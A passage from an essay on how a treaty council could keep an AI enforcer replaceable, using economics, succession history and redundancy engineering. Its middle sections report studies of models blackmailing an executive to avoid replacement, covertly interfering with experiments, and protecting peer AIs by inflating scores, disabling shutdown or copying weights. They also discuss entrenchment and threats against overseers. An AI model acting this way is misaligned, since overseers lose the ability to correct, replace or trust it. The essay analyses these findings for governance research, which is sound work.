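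(*a_I* − *a_S*)*B*(*I*)

where *a_I* is the incumbent's ability and *a_S* is the successor's. The gap grows with every unit invested, and the incumbent can bargain for part of it in pay or freedom of action. He therefore goes on investing after the company has stopped benefiting.

Suppose *B*(*I*) is 2√*I*, each unit of investment costs 1, and the two managers' abilities are 10 and 8. The company gains most from an investment of 100, which yields 100 after costs, and a successor would earn the company 40 less than the incumbent. If the incumbent invests 225, the company gains only 75 after costs, but a successor would now earn it 60 less. A manager who owned a sixth of the shares and could bargain for half of that difference would choose exactly 225, which leaves the company 25 worse off and gives the board more reason to keep him.

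An enforcer would be in the manager's position because it would be spending the council's money. Shleifer and Vishny contrast such a manager with suppliers who invest their own money in a relationship and invest too little because they fear exploitation. Personal ties can have the same effect as track. In their example, the film-maker Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross left as its chief executive. If defence ministries trusted an enforcer's warnings, officials might make similar threats on its behalf without being asked.

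An enforcer could become hard to replace without plotting to. Sensors designed around the incumbent's methods may be the best way to find secret projects. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments building on a manager's strengths are probably good for the company, even though they also entrench him. They also admit that a simpler explanation, that managers build whatever they enjoy building, would be extremely hard to disprove. A council would find it just as hard to prove that an enforcer had recommended something in order to stay in office.

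Shleifer and Vishny note that a board can often tell that an investment has made the company more dependent on its manager, even when it cannot tell whether the investment was worthwhile. For every large proposal, the council could ask how much worse another system would run what gets built, and count that against the proposal. If two sensor networks would find nearly the same number of projects, the council should buy the one that a successor could use.

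Companies also limit how much managers may invest, which stops some good projects along with the bad ones. They can offer job security or generous severance, so that managers have less reason to entrench themselves. A council might similarly promise to preserve a dismissed enforcer's weights and let copies do harmless work, though this would influence only a system that cared about such things.

### A warning that works like a threat

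An incumbent may tell the council, perhaps correctly, that letting its mandate lapse would be dangerous. Whether this is a threat depends partly on what the incumbent would do after a refusal. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), distinguished statements that only report the speaker's incentives from full threats. A shop that says it will match a rival's price cut is describing what it would want to do anyway. A full threat is a promise to do something that would hurt both sides and that the speaker would rather not do when the time came.

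The philosopher Martin Gunderson describes a dancer who tells his partner that he will step on her foot unless she keeps time with the music. This is a warning if he means he will do it by accident, and a threat if he means he will do it on purpose. Her foot will hurt as much either way, so she has the same reason to keep time. Likewise, an honest warning about what will happen if the mandate lapses gives a council as much reason to renew as a threat of equal harm would, and it gives the incumbent as much power over the terms.

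The council can still separate the two by asking how much of the danger the incumbent controls. In the earlier case with no successor, refusing renewal adds five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and the tolerance margin is 605. Suppose outside experts estimate that the added risk would be only one point if the incumbent left as helpfully as it could, by handing over its keys, records and list of suspected sites. The margin would then be 205. The other 400 comes from how the incumbent is expected to leave. If it could remove that danger without giving up much and declines to, its statement that a lapse would be dangerous is true partly because of its own choice.

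The incumbent's reaction to safety measures is also evidence of its motives. An incumbent that sincerely fears a lapse in its mandate should welcome anything that makes a lapse less dangerous, such as better records or a trained successor, while one that is using the danger to bargain loses power with every such measure. This test can mislead, since an honest incumbent might object to a particular successor that would leak secrets. But if the incumbent finds a fatal flaw in every proposed measure, the council should start to doubt its motives.

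A threat also usually comes with an offer, because it works only if giving in makes a difference. Suppose the incumbent hints that it will publish its surveillance files if the council refuses renewal. If the council puts the chance of publication at 40 per cent after a refusal and 30 per cent after a renewal, renewing reduces the risk by only ten percentage points. To make the hint more effective, the incumbent has to reassure the council that it won't publish the files if its mandate is renewed. It doesn't need to offer any such reassurance when it honestly forecasts what foreign laboratories would do if the mandate lapsed. If the forecast becomes milder whenever the council grants some unrelated request, it is probably also being used as a threat.

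An unspoken threat is harder to identify because there is no statement to examine. Schelling's account of bargaining includes tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch and interpret each other's behaviour. Suppose twelve states lose the same share of their sensors, six of them having voted for the cut, and detection then slows in only those six. The loss of sensors cannot explain the pattern, since all twelve lost them. If detection had slowed in six of the twelve at random, the chance that they would be the six that voted for the cut would be 1 in 924. The council should investigate, though the reason could be innocent. For instance, those states could have voted for the cut because they already planned to restrict inspections.

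An open threat to stop work is less believable than a warning when the enforcer cares only about stopping secret projects, because carrying out the threat would defeat that purpose. The council's vow to dismiss the enforcer has the same weakness, since keeping it would hurt the council. If the council ignored the threat, such an enforcer would keep working. It could make the threat believable only by removing its own ability to back down, perhaps with software that automatically shut down its sensors if the council voted against its wishes. Inspectors should look for such arrangements. A proud or angry human controller may be less predictable, since people sometimes hurt themselves to punish someone else.

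### How current models react to their own replacement

Researchers have some experimental evidence on whether an AI system would resist replacement even if nobody designed it to want to stay. *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025 by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, the model handled email for an invented company. It read that an executive was about to shut it down and replace it with a newer system, and that he was having an affair.

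Many of the models tried to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models did so even when the replacement would have pursued the same goals, so conflict over the company's direction was not the only cause. Instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not eliminate it.

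Critics objected that the scenario was artificial. The researchers had put a damaging secret next to the news of the shutdown and left the model few other ways to save itself, so it may have followed the plot they seemed to be setting up. Later work at Anthropic partly supports this objection. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the model read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

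That explanation is only mildly reassuring. An enforcer facing dismissal really would be in the kind of situation found in dramatic stories, and if it had learned from fiction how an AI behaves in one, the result could be the same. The models also did not seem to be just playing along with the testers. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only about 7 per cent of those where it said it was being tested.

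Training has since reduced the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested models for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training on examples of a model declining to misbehave in similar scenarios lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised a *user* facing a dilemma worked as well with far less text. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in the test.

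A council should be careful with such a score, because an enforcer that accepted dismissal in a hundred rehearsals might have learned to accept it only in rehearsals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like those in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models did. Anthropic did not train those later models on the scenarios, so their good scores are more meaningful, although the models may have read about the test.

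Newer models still act against instructions in other simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve of them in a fictional AI laboratory about to run an experiment that the model objected to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Every other model interfered in at least two of its 20 runs, but nearly always told the team. The conflict was over an experiment, not the model's own replacement, so the situation is closer to that of an enforcer that thinks the council has made a terrible decision. Such an enforcer might resist dismissal on principle, even if it did not care about its own survival.

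Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models, so these rates are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which is too small a sample to show whether suspecting a test made any difference.

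They also recall an incident outside the laboratory, in which an AI agent wrote code for matplotlib, a widely used charting program, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was an open attempt at coercion over a trivial matter, by an agent with almost no power. We cannot use the experiments and this incident to estimate how often a superintelligence built far more carefully, under a treaty, would attempt coercion. But they make it unwise to assume that a system will accept a human refusal just because nobody gave it a reason not to.

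### An enforcer that does not mind dismissal

If designers could build an enforcer that was indifferent to renewal, it would have no reason to threaten the council or to recommend sensors in order to keep its job, so it would not take hostages. That would be a gain, but the enforcer's developer or host state might still care whether its mandate was renewed.

Indifference to office is also harder to specify than it sounds. An enforcer that cares whether secret projects succeed after it leaves has a reason to train its successor well, but it also has a reason to stay if it believes the successor will miss more of them than it would. An enforcer that does not care what happens after its term would not resist dismissal, but designers would have to make helping with the handover part of its task, as with record-keeping. The council would then have to trust the enforcer to behave in a real dismissal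 as it had in the tests.

Even complete success would not reduce unintended dependence. The calculation of the margin does not include the incumbent's wishes, so without a successor the margin would still be 605. A council that discovered a serious flaw in its indifferent, honest and helpful enforcer would still have to renew it, even if the enforcer agreed that it ought to go.

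## Can a standby rival system make refusal possible?

A council that has lost trust in its enforcer can dismiss it safely only if something else can do the work. A standby system is a second AI that enforces nothing but that the council maintains so that it can take over. Engineers commonly classify backups as cold, warm or hot by how soon they could start. The table applies those labels to an enforcer, with illustrative times.

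| Standby | Could take over within | Data | Evidence that it works | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Six months | An archive, updated after the vote | Old test results | Found when needed |
| Warm | A week | Updated every few days | Regular tests on recent cases | Reserved and partly running |
| Hot | An hour | The incumbent's live feed | Daily verdicts to compare with the incumbent's | A full second set, always running |

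No standby would have any authority until the council voted. A standby could receive sensor data throughout the term and still be unable to block a training run, because the council would hold the keys that allow it to act. If renewing the incumbent and starting the standby both required consensus, one state could block both and cause a lapse. The treaty should therefore start the standby automatically when a renewal vote fails, so that the fallback is a different enforcer instead of no enforcer. A single state could still force a change that the others did not want, but that would be far less dangerous than a lapse.

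The faster a standby can take over, the smaller the tolerance margin. With no successor, refusing renewal added 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe over a ten-year term. If that risk builds up evenly, six months without enforcement adds 0.25 points and a week adds about 0.01. If the standby then serves as well as a good incumbent, the estimated margin is 30 with a cold standby, 6 with a warm one and 5 with a hot one. The 5 that remains with a hot standby comes from the transition itself, and no standby removes it.

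More of the risk would probably come early, because everyone would know the date of the vote and a group could have its chips and data ready. If all the danger fell in the first six months, a cold standby would leave the margin at 505, not much better than the 605 with no successor. But the council also knows the date and could start preparing a cold standby six months before every vote. A hot standby is worth its much higher cost mainly because it protects against surprises, such as a breakdown or a developer threatening to switch the enforcer off immediately.

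### The system that the enforcer exists to stop

An enforcer's job is to prevent other systems from becoming powerful enough to do what a standby would have to do. The conflict can be set out as an argument:

1. The mandate requires the enforcer to stop any system of comparable power that is not aligned to it.
2. A standby that could replace the enforcer must have comparable power.
3. A standby aligned to the enforcer would be useless to a council that no longer trusted the enforcer.
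4. So the enforcer must stop every useful standby, unless the mandate exempts it.
5. A standby that the enforcer may not stop could oppose the enforcer, or do the damage that the enforcer exists to prevent.

The duty to stop comparable systems comes from *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The council could exempt a standby by authorising it, but the world would still contain a second superintelligence.

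Neyman's alternative is for the enforcer to audit another superintelligence instead of blocking it. This might make a standby safe, but the enforcer would be approving its own replacement. If the audit extended to overseeing the training, as Neyman suggests it might, a self-interested enforcer could produce a standby that shared its aims, which would be harder to notice than a refusal to approve any candidate. The council would need other inspectors, who would probably need help from AI systems that the enforcer had not built.

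An exemption that stops the incumbent from looking inside the standby's data centre could also let a state with people on the staff use the chips for a secret project. The incumbent could still measure the building's electricity use from outside, but a hot standby draws full power all the time, so the incumbent would learn little. A cold standby is easier to watch, because any large use of power between tests would be suspicious.

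### Weaker, inactive or in other hands

One possible answer is that a standby doesn't need power comparable to the incumbent's, because it only has to outmatch the projects it polices. On a single crude scale of capability, if the incumbent is at 100 and the strongest AI that anyone else is allowed to run is at 50, a standby at 70 could do the job, and the incumbent could still stop it if it misbehaved.

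A weaker standby, at 70, would probably miss more projects, which would widen the tolerance margin. If the incumbent improved itself to 200 and then allowed others to reach 100, a standby still at 70 would be useless, so the council would have to either upgrade the standby in step or hold the rest of the world's AI below what the standby could police. A weaker standby also could not remove an incumbent that refused to leave.

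The council could instead keep a full-strength standby switched off, with its weights stored in a vault. A model that is not running cannot plan. But the council would have to guard the weights against theft, and the standby's knowledge would go out of date. The council would also have to start a superintelligence that nobody had watched for years while dismissing another. Running the standby for one week a year in an isolated data centre, on that year's cases, would reduce the last two problems. Each run would give it a chance to misbehave, though a week under close observation is much easier to guard than a decade of continuous operation.

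If a different state or company holds the standby, neither the incumbent nor its operator can easily tamper with it. However, the custodian then has a superintelligence that it might start for its own purposes. Splitting the standby among several custodians helps. Suppose there are three, each with a 2 per cent chance per term of being willing to misuse it and a separate 2 per cent chance of failing to cooperate when the council needs it. The chances that the standby is misused or unavailable depend on how many custodians must act together to start it.

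| Custodians needed to start the standby | Chance that enough would misuse it | Chance that it fails to start when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

Requiring two of the three custodians to agree looks like a sensible compromise if they decide independently, as assumed in the figures. But three allies might act together to misuse the standby, or to withhold it in a dispute with the rest of the council.

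If the incumbent would leave when told to, the council would get most of the benefit with the least danger from a standby that is somewhat weaker, inactive most of the time, and under split custody. If the incumbent would fight, the council would need a standby strong enough to defeat it, and would then have to worry about what that standby might do.

### Heirs to the throne

Rulers have long faced a similar choice about whether to name a successor, which the political scientist John Herz called the crown-prince problem in 1952. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain both sides of it in *Delivering Stability*. If an autocrat names nobody, his supporters cannot expect anyone to reward their loyalty after his death, so they start preparing for the struggle over who comes next. If he names an heir, the heir gains allies and has a reason to remove him early.

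In 1987 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, largely solves the problem. The supporters know who comes next, and the heir is young enough to wait for his father to die. Under another common medieval system, the throne passed to the ruler's brother, who was usually an experienced war leader but was nearly as old as the king and so had less time to wait. The brother resembles a hot standby because his readiness to rule at once also made him more dangerous.

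The evidence mostly supports Tullock. Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that fewer were deposed under primogeniture than under other succession systems. By 1801 every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies. They also cite Manuel Eisner's finding that murders of rulers fell from 1.1 per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth, as primogeniture spread, but so much else changed over those centuries that the decline is weak evidence by itself. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises later research on 27 monarchies, which linked primogeniture to fewer coups and fewer civil wars at successions.

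Modern dictatorships show a similar pattern. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) examined 258 postwar autocrats who were not monarchs. Where no party had chosen a ruler before, elites tended to accept the ruler's son as his successor, which fits Tullock's account of their fear of a leadership struggle. Frantz and Stein found in *Countering Coups* that dictators with institutional succession rules faced fewer coup attempts, because ambitious elites had more to gain by waiting.

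A sceptic could reply that rulers name successors only once they are already safe. Frantz and Stein tried to address this with instrumental variables, a statistical method that uses an outside influence on the rules to separate their effect from that of the ruler's existing security. The method is only as reliable as the outside influence chosen, so some doubt remains.

A standby should reassure the council as an heir reassures a monarchy. If twelve states each prefer a different successor, refusing renewal starts a quarrel among them, and some would rather keep a bad incumbent than risk another state's candidate. Choosing one standby at the start of the term avoids that. The incumbent should not choose the standby. Montesquieu blamed Russia's many upheavals on a rule that let the tsar pick anyone he liked as his heir. Primogeniture avoided such uncertainty but produced some incompetent kings,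 whereas a council could test its standby before naming it.

Kings had to rely on their sons' youth to keep them patient, but Tullock's reasoning does not apply here because an enforcer does not grow old. If councils dismissed enforcers as rarely as American cities dismissed cable companies, about once in 500 renewals, a standby could expect to wait 5,000 years for its turn. If it wanted the job, it would have a strong reason to make the incumbent look bad or bribe officials. Designers would therefore have to build a standby that did not want to take over.

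The studies also measure something slightly different from what the council needs. For a king who wants to keep his throne, fewer depositions count as success. The council wants a lawful dismissal to be easy and an unlawful takeover to be hard, so a rule that made every removal rarer would defeat the purpose of the vote. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng, 2021) comes closer to the council's problem, arguing that a succession rule has to let the old ruler leave peacefully and give the successor enough power to take office. A standby without its own hardware or data might pose no threat to the incumbent during the term, but it would also be unable to take over after the vote.

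### Two systems with one flaw

A standby is of little use if it has the same fault as the incumbent. When two systems fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier or an input, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A simple way to estimate how likely this is uses the beta factor, β, which is the share of each system's failures that come from a cause common to both. If each system fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is

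β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers common causes, which bring down both systems, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If *p* is 1 per cent and β is 0.1, the joint failure rate is about 0.11 per cent. If the systems failed independently, β would be zero and the rate would be 0.01 per cent, so a common cause behind one failure in ten makes a joint failure about eleven times as likely.

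The council can use the same figures to estimate how likely the standby is to work once the incumbent has failed. If the two systems fail independently, the chance that the standby has failed too is still 1 per cent. With β at 0.1, it is about 11 per cent.

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a test of this from the 1980s. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program, which decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the program among themselves, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

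In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and the worst failed less than 1 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and some came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For instance, more than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line.

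Knight and Leveson warned that their result concerned one small problem and did not show that multiple versions are useless. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies, working in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. In a million further tests, these programs produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs drew the wrong circle around three points, a mistake that appeared across companies and languages.

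Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no trio failed more than 419 times. Voting protected against one unusually bad program, but not against a mistake that two of the three shared. A council with one incumbent and one standby could not take a majority vote, but it could at least investigate the cases where the two systems disagreed.

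Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot easily rule out failures that very reliable systems share. If two systems each fail independently once in 10,000 cases, they fail together once in 100 million. Testers would need hundreds of millions of realistic cases to see a few joint failures, but an enforcer might meet only a few dozen real secret projects in a decade.

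### How alike are different companies' models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors across more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, where random guessing would give a third. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This is discouraging for a standby system, because it and the enforcer would both be extremely capable. Part of the pattern might come from faulty answer keys, since two excellent models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

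The similarity also appears in other tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecast errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. Human analysts may therefore be worth keeping as a check on both the incumbent and the standby, even if each analyst is much less capable than either system.

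Buying the standby from a different company gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent for the same family. With another way of reading the verdicts, the share was higher for different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent.

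Their formula suggests that the choice of supplier would matter more for an enforcer. If two models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

When models make many errors, as they did in this experiment, much of the overlap is coincidence, which lowering ρ does not reduce. At an error rate of 1 per cent, almost none of it is. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 then reduces joint failures from 0.37 to 0.27 per cent, a fall of more than a quarter. With errors this rare, ρ is also almost equal to β, so if an enforcer and its standby were as alike as these models from different families, β would be about 0.26 rather than 0.1. It is hard to know whether errors about simple claims are a good guide to errors in finding hidden data centres.

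*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that a different supplier is weak evidence of independence, because companies train on much of the same public data, adapt the same base models and use the same tests. An enforcer and its standby would also share the text of the mandate, the sensors and possibly the incumbent's past verdicts. The council could give the standby some sensors of its own. It could also have two teams separately write out what the mandate requires and compare the results before anyone builds a system. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier software project that found errors by comparing two independent specifications.

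Keeping a dozen standbys would not solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families carried about as much information as two independent judges. By the same calculation, no number of similar models would carry more information than about 2.6 independent judges. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all 67 failed the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. This was about two and a half times the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models, though it rests on only 17 problems. A flaw common to the whole industry may therefore be more likely than comparisons between pairs suggest.

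For the council's vote, a shared flaw is less damaging than it sounds. If the standby turns out to behave as badly as the incumbent, the council has paid for a transition and gained nothing, but its new enforcer is no worse than the old one. Let *s* be the chance of this, and suppose that otherwise the standby serves as well as a good enforcer. The tolerance margin is then

(*T* + *qD*)/(1 − *s*)

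where *T* is the cost of the transition and *qD* the expected harm from any added risk of catastrophe. For a warm standby, *T* + *qD* is 6. If *s* is 0.26, the margin rises only to about 8. If the standby is nearly a copy of the incumbent and *s* is 0.9, it rises to 60. Moderate similarity therefore leaves the council able to refuse. It does more harm in an emergency, when whatever stopped the incumbent may stop the standby as well.

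### Would a standby protect the incumbent?

The crown-prince problem arises because an heir may be too eager to take over. Experiments on current models point to the opposite danger, that a standby system may be too reluctant to replace the incumbent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave AI models tasks that could lead to another AI's shutdown, such as grading its work or clearing the server that held its weights. The models had information about their past dealings with the other AI, but nobody asked them to protect that AI.

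All eight models in the study tried to protect another AI from shutdown at least some of the time. Some inflated the other AI's score to keep it above the shutdown threshold, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Others disabled the shutdown process or copied the other AI's weights to another server. They did this even for an AI they recognised as uncooperative, and more often for one with a good record of cooperation, at rates of up to 99 per cent.

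A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, retested five of the models. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also replaced the AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal, and the four models in that test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. A general reluctance to harm a colleague is therefore a more likely explanation than loyalty among machines.

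Such leniency would still be a problem because the council would be tempted to use the standby to check the incumbent's logs, and might renew a bad enforcer on the standby's advice. A standby that had worked closely with the incumbent for ten years might be an especially poor judge, since the models in the experiments were more protective of good partners. The council could limit contact between the two systems, for example by sending sensor data directly to the standby instead of through the incumbent.

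The models in the experiments had nothing to gain from the other AI's shutdown, whereas the standby would get the incumbent's job. This incentive might lead it to invent faults instead of hiding them. The council could test for both problems by giving the standby unlabelled records from several systems, some with planted violations and some without, and checking how often it missed a planted violation or reported one that wasn't there. A very capable standby might recognise the incumbent's work without a label, so a good result would be encouraging but not conclusive.

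The takeover also shouldn't depend on the standby's willingness to shut the incumbent down. People could cut off the incumbent's access to sensors and networks, so that the standby would only have to start its own work. The standby might refuse to do even that. In the experiments, some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, openly refused to carry out their tasks because they considered the other AI's shutdown unethical. An open refusal is better than sabotage, but if the standby refused on the night of a failed vote, the council would face the lapse that the standby was meant to prevent. The council would need to find out well before the vote whether the standby would start work.

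## Does dividing the work between two enforcers keep each replaceable?

The council could keep two enforcers doing the same kind of work throughout the term, which buyers call dual-sourcing. It would then not have to wonder whether a standby would start. If it dismissed one enforcer, the other would already have keys, sensors and years of recent practice, so the tolerance margin should be close to 6, as it was with a practised successor.

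Two working systems also let the council estimate how many projects its enforcers miss, which it could not learn from one system alone. Suppose both search the same sites without seeing each other's results. System A finds 30 projects, system B finds 28, and 21 appear on both lists, so A found three-quarters of B's projects. If A also found three-quarters of all projects, there are about 40, of which the two systems have found 37 and missed three. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the systems fail independently. If they tend to miss the same projects, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low.

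### A rival as a promise to the buyer

A supplier can sometimes gain by helping a competitor. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) models a company whose new product is useful only to customers who first pay a setup cost, such as retraining their staff. Suppose the product is worth 100 to a customer and setup costs 40. The customer would gain by buying at any price below 60. But once the customer has spent the 40, the company can charge almost 100, and a customer who foresees this won't buy. If the company lets in a rival, so that competition will later hold the price at 50, the customer gains 10 and the company makes a sale it would have lost.

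Farrell and Gallini found that committing to later competition can raise a monopolist's profits when buyers' setup costs are large, but that the monopolist can usually earn as much without the commitment when those costs are small. Buyers sometimes insist on such a commitment anyway. When IBM chose an Intel chip for its first personal computer in 1981, it told Intel to license the design to other manufacturers.

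Governments that adopt an enforcer also disband their inspectors and build sensors around the new system. A developer or host state that wants them to sign the treaty therefore has a reason to propose a second enforcer itself. It would have to do so before the governments gave up their inspectors, because a promise to admit a rival later is no more reliable than a promise of good terms later.

A second source can also help a buyer find out whether the first is telling the truth. *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a weapon developer that knows its own costs and a government that does not. The developer makes the first batch, and a second company then bids against it for the rest. The government can also buy a different, more expensive weapon. Suppose the developer's cost is either 60 or 90, and the alternative costs 100. If the government always paid what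 the developer claimed, a developer whose cost is 60 would claim 90. If the government instead switches to the alternative whenever the developer claims 90, a developer whose cost is 60 does better to admit it. The government then pays 10 too much when the cost really is 90, but it gets honest answers the rest of the time.

The council's vow to dismiss a bad incumbent failed because carrying it out could mean a catastrophic lapse. A vow to move work to a slightly worse second enforcer is much easier to keep. Demski, Sappington and Spiller (1987), in *Managing Supplier Switching*, add that a second supplier's costs are evidence about the first's, and that replacing the incumbent can pay even if the newcomer is known to cost more. If one enforcer says it needs 16 units of surveillance and the other finds as many projects with 10, the council has good reason to question the request.

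### What the second source costs

Manufacturers' costs fall with practice. On a typical "90 per cent" experience curve, each doubling of output cuts the labour needed for the next unit by a tenth. If a buyer splits an order equally between two companies, each goes through one doubling fewer, so its units cost about 11 per cent more. Competition then has to lower prices by about 10 per cent to cancel that increase, and by more to cover the cost of a second factory.

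In *Second Sourcing* (1989), Riordan and Sappington concluded from a model of defence procurement that a second source often has limited value and in many cases leaves society worse off than a single one. But *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* finds that splitting the work lowers the total expected cost in some cases, even with learning and entry costs. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* favours a second source when production capacity is cheap, because the newcomer might replace the incumbent entirely. It also favours one when capacity is expensive, if demand may grow and the newcomer's costs are fairly low, because the newcomer then handles only the overflow. A single source does better when the cost of capacity is between these extremes.

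These models cover the costs of purchases where a failure would be expensive but survivable. A council that fears a superintelligence in hostile hands should be willing to spend much more. It could also avoid some of the lost learning by having each enforcer train on the other's cases as well as its own. But the more the enforcers learn from each other, the more alike they become, which raises the risk of a common-cause failure and makes comparing them less informative.

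### The Great Engine War

In the 1970s the US Air Force depended on Pratt & Whitney alone for the engines of its F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engine, the F100, wore out quickly and sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight, according to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. Pratt & Whitney was reluctant to fix every fault without more money, so Congress paid General Electric to develop a rival. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* gives the cost as more than $376 million for the new engine and $600 million for making the F100 more competitive.

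The Air Force then divided its order between the companies every year.

| Fiscal year | Pratt & Whitney engines | General Electric engines | General Electric's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 40 | 120 | 75% |
| 1986 | 159 | 184 | 54% |
| 1987 | 160 | 205 | 56% |
| 1988 | 181 | 147 | 45% |
| 1989 | 159 | 100 | 39% |
| 1990 | 70 | 39 | 36% |

The first-year figures overstate General Electric's success, because Pratt & Whitney already had an order for another 120 engines under its old contract. Over the six years the two companies' totals were almost equal, at 795 and 769 engines. General Electric had therefore caught up with an incumbent whose engine had flown two million hours, which is encouraging evidence that an early lead does not always last.

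The threat of losing orders made Pratt & Whitney offer improvements sooner than the Air Force had been led to expect without competition. Both companies committed to prices for six years, although the government had previously obtained fixed prices only after an engine had been in service for several years. The Air Force also required them to explain how it could buy critical parts elsewhere. In 1990 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability* rated the new engines twice as good as the old ones for reliability and ease of maintenance.

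It is less clear whether the competition saved money. *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the first split award cost more than giving the whole order to either company would have. The auditors still thought the decision reasonable, because the Air Force expected later savings, more responsive suppliers, a larger production base and protection against disruption. Two years later, the Air Force predicted savings of more than $4 billion over 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Still Top Engine Builder for Air Force*. It expected to spend $16 billion after those savings, about a fifth less than it would have spent without them.

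Pratt & Whitney said in 2006 that there was "no evidence" of any saving (Bolkcom, 2009, *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*). By then it was trying to keep a second engine out of the new F-35 fighter, so it had an interest in the answer, as the Air Force had in 1986. *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition* (Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues, 2012) estimated that earlier engine competitions saved 11 to 18 per cent on the purchase price. Woolsey and colleagues had to guess what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival, and the company had introduced a much improved engine just as the competition began. Their estimate also leaves out the cost of lost learning. According to the Congressional Research Service, most studies conclude that the main benefit was a more responsive supplier rather than a lower price.

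Later estimates of the savings needed to justify a second engine for the F-35 depended heavily on what the analyst counted. Woolsey and colleagues put the extra cost of the second engine at $8.8 billion. To recover that from the purchase price alone, competition would have had to save 40 per cent, which they considered implausible. If the companies also competed for maintenance, the required saving fell to 18 per cent of the combined cost. A Pentagon cost group estimated the required saving at 25.6 per cent and the GAO at 10.3 to 12.3 per cent. The GAO's estimate was lower partly because it expected rival companies to pay for more of their own improvements.

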